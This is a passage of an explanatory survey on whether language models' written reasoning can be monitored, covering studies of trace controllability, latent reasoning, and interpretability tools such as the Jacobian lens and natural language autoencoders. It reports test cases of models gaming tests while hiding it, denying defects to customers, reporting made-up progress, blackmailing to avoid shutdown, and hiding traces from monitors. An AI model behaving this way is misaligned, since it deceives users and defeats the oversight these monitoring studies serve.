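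They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could remove it. More reinforcement learning could make traces less like English, and rewards for how traces look could make them less accurate accounts of the model's reasoning. Developers could also adopt designs that do long reasoning in vectors instead of words. The necessity argument would not apply to such a model, because the model could carry intermediate results forward without writing tokens.

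### Limited control over the trace

A model could deliberately mislead its readers if it could compute one thing while writing another. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave evidence that models had little of this ability. The researchers built over 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to add a certain word to every sentence. They counted how often the models followed the instruction.

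The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold in one OLMo-3 model during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

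If models can't shape their traces at will, a trace is less likely to be staged for the reader. This supports the report condition, but the condition can fail in other ways. Claude 1.0 gave a false reason for judging the Wayne Rooney sentence implausible, though nobody had asked it to conceal the real one. A model's language can also change without deliberate control, as the use of "wait" did in the OLMo-3 run that Kou and colleagues studied.

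The tasks are also only a rough measure of the ability that matters. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase letters might still be able to leave out a fact. OpenAI acknowledges that the test could overestimate or underestimate control, and that nobody yet understands why control is low or whether it will stay low. But Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control.

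### How the premises are changing

Both necessity and limited control depend on what models can do, and newer models can do more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models with better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity, reason better without a trace. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. The researchers also found that some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a trace.

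Pretraining strengthens the case for agreement by teaching models to use words as people do, but better pretraining also weakens it by letting them solve more problems without writing any words. A model that could follow sixteen swaps in one pass would not need to write the 4 and the 5 in the cup problem. If it wrote them anyway, they would be correct and might match its activations, but its answer might not depend on them.

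draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping would let a model do more sequential work between tokens, so the point at which it has to write would come later.

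The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sees the same trend in its tests of models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

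Models can now do much more without writing. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are, but they don't measure how many operations the model performs in sequence. A student's 40 minutes may include a lot of searching that a model can do in parallel, or can skip because it recognises the type of problem.

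AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In March, OpenAI found that a model's control over its written reasoning fell sharply during one OLMo-3 reinforcement learning run. But its November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text that other models wrote. Training models to reason therefore doesn't reliably produce low control. OpenAI describes control and the ability to reason without a written trace as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects the two together to make models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

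OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, provides a more direct measurement. When the model misbehaved in OpenAI's standard tests, its traces contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. Like the result of Google's small training run, this is evidence against the report condition, but it doesn't show that any word has changed its meaning.

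### Rewarding traces for being informative

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative traces, rather than rely on habits and limits. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a trace for how much a reader can learn from it about the output that follows. Their method needs no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for.

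The quantity they try to increase is the mutual information between the trace Z and the output O, given the prompt X. It measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known. To estimate it, they have the model write several traces for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. For a trace z and its output o, the reward is

(1 / length of o) × [ ln p(o | x, z) − ln( average of p(o | x, z′) ) ],

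where the average runs over all the traces z′ in the group, including z. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the part in square brackets is ln(0.8 / 0.35) = 0.83. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, because reading the trace doesn't help to predict it. To concentrate on the least informative traces, the researchers cap the reward so that the top quarter of each group gains nothing from being more informative still.

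On its own, this reward could encourage a private code. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the probabilities of outputs after a given trace can move from those of the starting model, which penalizes giving an old trace a new meaning. Limiting only the overall distribution of outputs wouldn't be enough, because the model could keep that distribution while changing which traces lead to which outputs.

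They first tried the method on models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor because of other training. One, a small Qwen model, often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its traces didn't reveal this. Another, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, denied product defects to customers. In each case, a separate language model read the trace and tried to detect the bad behaviour.

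| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: programs that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen: programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen: bad programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS: denied a defect that existed | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-OSS: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer traces don't explain the improvement in the Qwen model. When the researchers rewarded length alone, its traces grew about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the bad programs. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of the programs passed all tests.

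Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a trace can become more informative. The model can behave as before but describe its behaviour more openly, which they call revelation, or it can change both its reasoning and its behaviour, which they call replacement. They combined traces and models from before and after training and found that most of the increase in correct programs came from replacement. The trained model wrote traces that the earlier model would also have turned into correct code. The monitor also got better at detecting the remaining bad programs, which fits revelation.

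A third test used a GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned to write shorter traces. A language model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains. The scale comes from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and Anwar and colleagues combined the two scores as

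√(legibility × coverage).

On GPQA-Diamond, shortening had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

The method also had some effect on models that nobody had made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, a Qwen monitor that read part of a trace became better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. A probe on the activations improved by 3 to 9 points, so the relevant information became easier to find inside the model as well as in the text. But on one set, a separate score for whichever kind of answer was harder to predict got worse for both the monitor and the probe.

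The evidence that the written steps became more important to the answer is weaker. By Du and colleagues' measure, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's traces containing at least one consequential step rose from 24% to 32% when the prompt hinted at an answer and from 15% to 18% when it didn't, but the margins of error overlap considerably. The traces also became about twice as long, which gave each one more chances to contain such a step.

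### The same information in a different code

A trace can be informative even if the model doesn't use its words in their ordinary sense. In the cup problem, writing 14 and 15 instead of 4 and 5 gives the later passes the same information. The same is true of any recoding that the model can reverse, so mutual information can't distinguish plain English from a private code.

The limit on outputs does more to keep meanings ordinary, because it keeps the trained model's response to a trace close to the starting model's. If the starting model treated its traces as ordinary English, the trained one probably will too. But if the starting model already used "handle the special case" as a code for cheating, the limit would help preserve that code. The limit also covers only the step from the complete trace to the output, so one line could affect the next in a new way as long as the whole trace still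 led to the same answer. Anwar and colleagues say that their method discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out.

Their results with outside readers are better evidence of shared meaning. The monitors were separate models, so they could use the extra information only if they could read it. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also all rated the recovered GPT-OSS traces as easier to monitor than the shortened ones. However, language models may share conventions that people don't, as with traces that transfer from one model to another.

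A trace and an output can also agree without the output depending on the words. Before training, the Qwen model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the expected test results built in. After training, the description matched the program more often. The researchers cut traces short to measure how much they influenced the program. This shows whether the removed text mattered, but not how the model understood it. They could test the meaning more directly by changing "return the sum of the list" to "return the largest number" in a trace and checking whether the model then writes a program that finds the largest number.

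## Translating internal states into words

Researchers can check whether a model's activations encode the content of its trace by translating the activations into text and comparing that text with the trace. Unlike a probe, which finds only the information it was trained to find, a translation may also reveal content that the trace leaves out. These methods mainly test the encoding condition, though some of the experiments also provide evidence about use and report.

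The simplest method is the logit lens, which Li and colleagues used to read intermediate layers with the model's own unembedding. It works fairly well near the end of a model, where the residual stream is already close to its final form. Earlier layers may store the same concept in a different direction, in which case the unembedding picks out the wrong words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to think of Mars and then of its colour. The logit lens produced "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" before that.

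### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a correction for this problem in July 2026. They measure how a small change to the stream at one layer typically affects the stream at the end. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two streams. If h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, the Jacobian lens uses

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

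where the average covers all positions t, the same and all later positions t′, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The readout for an activation h is then

softmax( U × norm( J(ℓ) × h ) ),

where U is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) changes nothing.

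Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and an intermediate layer stored "spider" in the first while the unembedding read it from the second. If the later layers usually copied the first number into the second, J(ℓ) would include that step, so the Jacobian lens would detect "spider" but the logit lens would not.

A word ranks high in the readout if the activation would make the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later, on average across many contexts. The model may not actually write it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing it out. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the text contained no arithmetic.

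An older method, the tuned lens, also uses a separate correction for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. In the Mars example, it gave "red" from early on and never ranked "Mars" first. An activation that represents Mars makes "red" a good guess, so the tuned lens will report the answer before the model has computed it. A Jacobian is less likely to do this because it measures the effect of a small change in the activation.

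The lens assigns every vocabulary token a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In their measurements, the part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance.

This small part has a large effect on answers. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent "spider" internally without writing the word. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

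Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also derived a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split that direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed 61% of the answers in the expected way, although it held only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part changed 28%, but only 6% when the researchers prevented the J-space from changing in response.

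### Reasoning with the J-space removed

To find out what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for the words the model was most likely to write next, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before. On translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets, it did much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. With the strongest form of removal, it got almost none of the two-step questions right.

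In several of the unaffected tasks, the model chooses or copies an answer, while in several of the affected ones it writes freely. The removal might therefore have damaged the model's writing and not its reasoning. This is less likely given the results for school mathematics, where the model did much worse when it had to answer immediately, but its performance fell considerably less when it wrote out its working, which is also free writing.

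Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its J-space. This agrees with the argument that models need a trace for long computations. It also suggests that written and unwritten intermediate results can serve the same purpose, but it doesn't rule out a private code.

The lens also misses some of the information that models use. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked about the length.

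### Training a model on what it would say

If models reason silently with the same representations they use for speech, training a model on what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *counterfactual reflection training*. They had Haiku 4.5 start on tasks from a pool of 10,000, stopped each attempt at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to write these answers without them, but didn't train it on any other part of the attempt.

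The researchers tested the model in two situations without asking it to reflect. In the first, it had to report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted one. In the second, its instructions contained a hidden order to mislead users, for example by exaggerating legal risks. The scores run from 0 for openly admitting the problem to 1 for full deception. The researchers also repeated the tests after removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth".

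| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | After training | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The improvement alone is weak evidence about the J-space, since training a model on honest text could make it more honest for many reasons. Removing the directions gives better evidence, particularly on the first test, where it undid most of the improvement but didn't change the original model's score. However, a model may need the directions for "honestly" and "truth" to write an admission, so some of the effect could come from interfering with what it wrote rather than how it reasoned beforehand.

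If the two share representations, this is another reason to expect the encoding condition to hold. A model that has silently worked out a remainder would already have it in a form it can put into words, but it could still leave it out of its trace.

### What a match with the trace can show

A trace and the readout could both contain the word "wait" even if the model used it in an unusual way, because the lens labels each direction with the token the model would write. In the thought experiment where a model's "so" and "wait" are swapped, the readout would contain "wait" wherever the original model's readout contained "so". The readout would match the trace, but a reader who took "wait" in its usual sense would misunderstand both.

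Swapping concepts gives better evidence that words have their ordinary meaning than any match between two texts. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model gave the number of legs an ant has. This is the same kind of test as changing 147 to 148 in a trace, but it changes a word the model never wrote.

A mismatch between the readout and the model's reply can also be informative. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress instead. While it processed the fabricated results, the readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it with planted text, but its reply didn't mention this.

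It is harder to show that such a recognition caused what the model did. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the model wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But the removal also largely stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the silent recognition from the effect of the model reading its own written statement.

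The lens has other limits:

- It covers only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all.
- It returns a list of words without the relations between them. This is the problem that Chalmers described with *kill* and *humans*.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it.
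- Some readouts in later layers make no sense to people either.

The lens is therefore more useful for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it. It takes little enough compute for wide use, and even a version averaged over ten passages outperformed the older lenses in the researchers' tests. Outside researchers have reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, so those findings aren't limited to Anthropic's models.

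### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), another Anthropic team (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a method that translates activations into whole sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone.

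If h is the activation, V(h) the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) the reconstruction, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means that the text removes 70% of the error that remains when one knows only the average.

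The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first, because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. They gave passages of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this training, the variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

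In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from its own errors. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its earlier style. The fraction of variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, though some gains were small.

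The verbaliser and reconstructor could have developed a private code, because the loss doesn't require readable text. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on the exact wording. Like the paraphrase test for traces, this test doesn't rule out a code carried by the content rather than the wording.

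The reconstructor also lets researchers change an activation by editing its explanation. When asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended it with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that position.

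With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The explanation had therefore identified something that influenced the rhyme, but the activation at that layer and position was probably only part of the plan.

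Explanations also contain false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. In the couplet example, some explanations quoted the line "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, an explanation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. False statements stayed about equally common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

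The method can also miss content that the model has just written. In another version of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, but explanations of the activations right next to those words didn't mention a test. Content missing from an explanation therefore doesn't prove that the encoding condition has failed, because the explanation may be incomplete.

### Asking questions about an activation

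An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they know the answers. For example, if an instruction told the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, the oracle learns to identify that topic from an activation recorded later in the conversation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles trained starting from their verbaliser did better than oracles with no earlier practice in turning activations into text. A form of practice that took less compute, in which the model learned to reproduce the words just before an activation, often worked about as well.

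Oracles are convenient for checking a particular statement in a trace, but the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model believes its user is Russian might guess from the question alone. A verbaliser isn't given such a question, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages, and the verbaliser's explanations mentioned Russian before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

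Small changes in wording also shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles confidently made up answers. For example, when asked to explain a reply to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one invented a story about memorable brand names.

### VERITAS

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the Jacobian lens to build VERITAS, a detector for unfaithful traces. They divided each trace into five equal phases and averaged the activations in each phase at every layer. They then calculated the average difference in these activations between paired faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, and looked for words whose lens directions were closest to that difference. They called these words anchors. On one benchmark, the anchors that best separated faithful from unfaithful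 traces included "text", "provided" and "assess".

For a new trace, VERITAS calculates three kinds of features. *Map* measures how strongly the activations align with the anchors at layer ℓ and phase p:

Map(ℓ, p) = Σ s(w) × cos( h(ℓ, p), v(w) ) / Σ s(w),

where v(w) is the lens direction for anchor w, and s(w) is its similarity to the difference between faithful and unfaithful traces. *Profile* gives the average alignment with each anchor separately. *Dynamics* measures whether the alignments keep changing in the same direction from one layer or phase to the next. A simple classifier combines the features.

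These are the results with activations from Qwen3-4B, given as balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%:

| Benchmark | Language model reading the trace | Probe on the trace's last token | Tracking the answer's probability | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 58.1% | 81.9% | 63.1% | 85.2% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: algebra | 67.3% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: logic | 60.6% | 56.1% | 70.9% | 71.9% |
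| FaithCoT-Bench: common misconceptions | 57.1% | 55.9% | 72.2% | 76.8% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: biomedicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 64.1% |

VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, more than nine percentage points above the best alternative for each model. The abstract gives a gain of 28.4% over a language model reading the trace, which doesn't match the detailed results. The comparison also somewhat favours VERITAS, because Wang and colleagues report its best-scoring combination of settings but fixed the probe's layer in advance.

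What VERITAS detects depends on how the benchmarks define faithfulness. BonaFide uses a version of the hint test, and counts a trace as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. By this standard, 87.5% of its 1,016 traces are unfaithful. The label depends on the trace's text, which the activations of any model that reads the trace will reflect. VERITAS could therefore do well by detecting whether the text acknowledges relying on the hint. The language models that read the traces directly did badly at this, but they had only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

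Expert annotators decided which traces in FaithCoT-Bench were faithful, and they largely agreed with one another. But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies to these labels too.

The activations may not come from the model that wrote the trace. Wang and colleagues ran every finished trace through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the FaithCoT-Bench traces. If GPT-4o-mini chose an answer for a reason it never wrote down, Qwen's activations can't contain a record of that reason. At best, they can reflect signs of it in the text.

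Wang and colleagues also compared activations and text more directly, by expressing both using the lens's word directions. On questions about common misconceptions, the two changed more similarly during faithful traces than during unfaithful ones, especially near the end. This comparison comes closer to testing the encoding condition, but the classifier doesn't use it. The detection scores therefore show that a reader's activations help predict the benchmark's labels, not that faithful traces match the computation that produced them.

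### The translation needs checking too

Comparing a reasoning trace with a translation of the model's activations only checks one text against another. If a verbaliser writes that the model is "deciding to soften bad news", researchers still have to check whether that is true. A third model could interpret the verbaliser's activations, but its account would need checking too.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. They distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what it does. For example, an explanation might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second part with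 a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class wouldn't necessarily make the reconstruction worse.

Suppose a model had only two possible activations, and the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for one and "dog" for the other. The reconstructor could recover both activations perfectly from these words, even if neither activation had anything to do with animals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how false statements affect reconstruction by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that a claim can improve reconstruction by pointing to roughly the right activation, whether or not the claim is true. All the claims in this test were about the input text, so it provides no evidence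 about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

The objection shows that explanations can be false, but it doesn't show that they usually are. Both the verbaliser and the reconstructor begin as copies of a model trained on human text, and the penalty discourages unusual writing. They may use words in the ordinary way for the same reasons that a reasoning model may in its trace. But this is again a reason to expect agreement, and researchers who rely on it can't also use the translation as independent proof.

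Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, recommend looking for recurring themes in the explanations, treating them as hypotheses, and testing them with other methods. In one case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had calculated the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, supported this.

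They also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. AI agents with access to the explanations could discover the aim without seeing the model's training data. This is useful evidence because the researchers already knew the model's aim.

Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is hardest to get where people most want to use the method. Nobody can look up whether an ordinary model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the explanations' mentions of testing varied as expected. The explanations mentioned testing in 4% of a sample of real coding sessions, but in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model itself never wrote that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to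 reduce the mentions.

These results are good evidence that the activations carry information related to being tested. But Šekrst and Geld point out that activations representing only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. "This prompt looks artificial" and "I am being tested" are different thoughts, and a model might act on one without having the other.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of an explanation separately, together with the rate of false statements that people can check. They would treat descriptions of what an activation does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The reconstructor makes such tests fairly easy because researchers can edit the description, as in the rabbit example, and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its accuracy doesn't support the description. If it changes, researchers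 can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the new description predicts.

Researchers can avoid an endless series of translations by checking an explanation against what the model does. In the divisor problem, they could take an explanation that the model will use a remainder of 147, change the number to 148, and apply the difference between the two versions to the model's internal state before it writes its next line. If the explanation is right and the edit is precise enough, the model should write 462 = 3 × 148 + 18.

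## Tracing and altering the computation itself

Researchers can test the use condition directly by changing a model's activations and predicting what it will write. They can test the report condition by following a result back to the states that produced it and comparing those states with the steps in the trace.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model does what the researchers want to explain, and in the corrupted run it doesn't. They save the internal states from the clean run, then repeat the corrupted run, replacing one state with the corresponding saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If the output moves towards that of the clean run, the saved state contains something that affects the output.

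To measure how far it moves, researchers can use the margin M, the score of the right answer minus the score of its best competitor:

recovery = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted).

If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half of the difference.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, applied this to whole traces, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 32 school word problems. In the clean run, the prompt contained a worked example, so the model wrote out its steps. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer, so the model answered at once. They took the output of each attention head at each token of the clean run's trace and inserted it into the corrupted run at the point where the model was about to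 answer. Patching one head at a time hardly changed anything. They then grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched them all together. This moved the answers considerably closer to the clean run's. States from a different problem's trace had a weaker effect, and random numbers didn't reproduce the effect.

A successful patch shows that a state is enough to shift the answer, but not that the model needs it. Dura and colleagues therefore also set the output of the chosen heads to zero and measured accuracy:

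| Heads set to zero | Writing a trace | Answering at once | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Heads chosen by patching from the same problem | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Heads chosen by their response to random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Heads chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Accuracy fell to zero, but disabling heads that merely respond strongly to random activations did almost as much damage, leaving 12.5%, or four of the 32 problems, correct. The damaged model also lost the phrase that introduces its answer and confused the worked example with the question. These heads help the model produce working in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the value of any particular number in the trace. Kudo and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic puzzles by predicting the exact answer that the copied states should produce.

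### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A head's output or a complete state mixes many kinds of information, so patching it can't show which kind made the difference. Single neurons are not much better, because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It turns a state r into a much longer list of numbers a, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

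a = σ(E r + b)

r̂ = D a + c,

where E, D, b and c are trained weights and σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few entries of a to be active at once. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the model's activations. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To remove a feature whose activation is 3, they subtract three times its direction from the state.

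A transcoder has a similar design, but learns to reproduce what an MLP does to its input, so it can take the MLP's place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in 2024 to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea with features that can write to all later layers. They use it to build attribution graphs, which map the steps from a prompt to one output token:

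1. They train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs. The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million features.
2. They run the real model on a prompt and record where its attention heads look. They fix those attention patterns and add the difference between each MLP's real output and its imitation as an "error node". On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the same output as the real model.
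3. For each active feature s, they calculate its direct effect on a later feature t as its activation times a connection strength, a(s) × w(s, t). If s has an activation of 2 and the strength is 0.5, it contributes 1. The contributions to t add up to its total input.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
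5. They group features that play similar roles, and label the groups.
6. They suppress or replace groups in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because two systems can give the same output on a prompt for different reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this step with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using two routes at once.

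Graphs can leave out steps that the model performs. *Circuit Tracing* treats attention as fixed, so its graphs show what information moved between positions but not why. The transcoders can also merge steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with known workings, the transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct connections. The transcoders still matched the model's behaviour, and a common method for keeping features sparse encouraged the replacement. In the Dallas example, a graph with this fault would show only the shortcut. An intermediate step in a graph has good evidence behind it when an intervention confirms it, but the model may also have performed steps that are missing from the graph.

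### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

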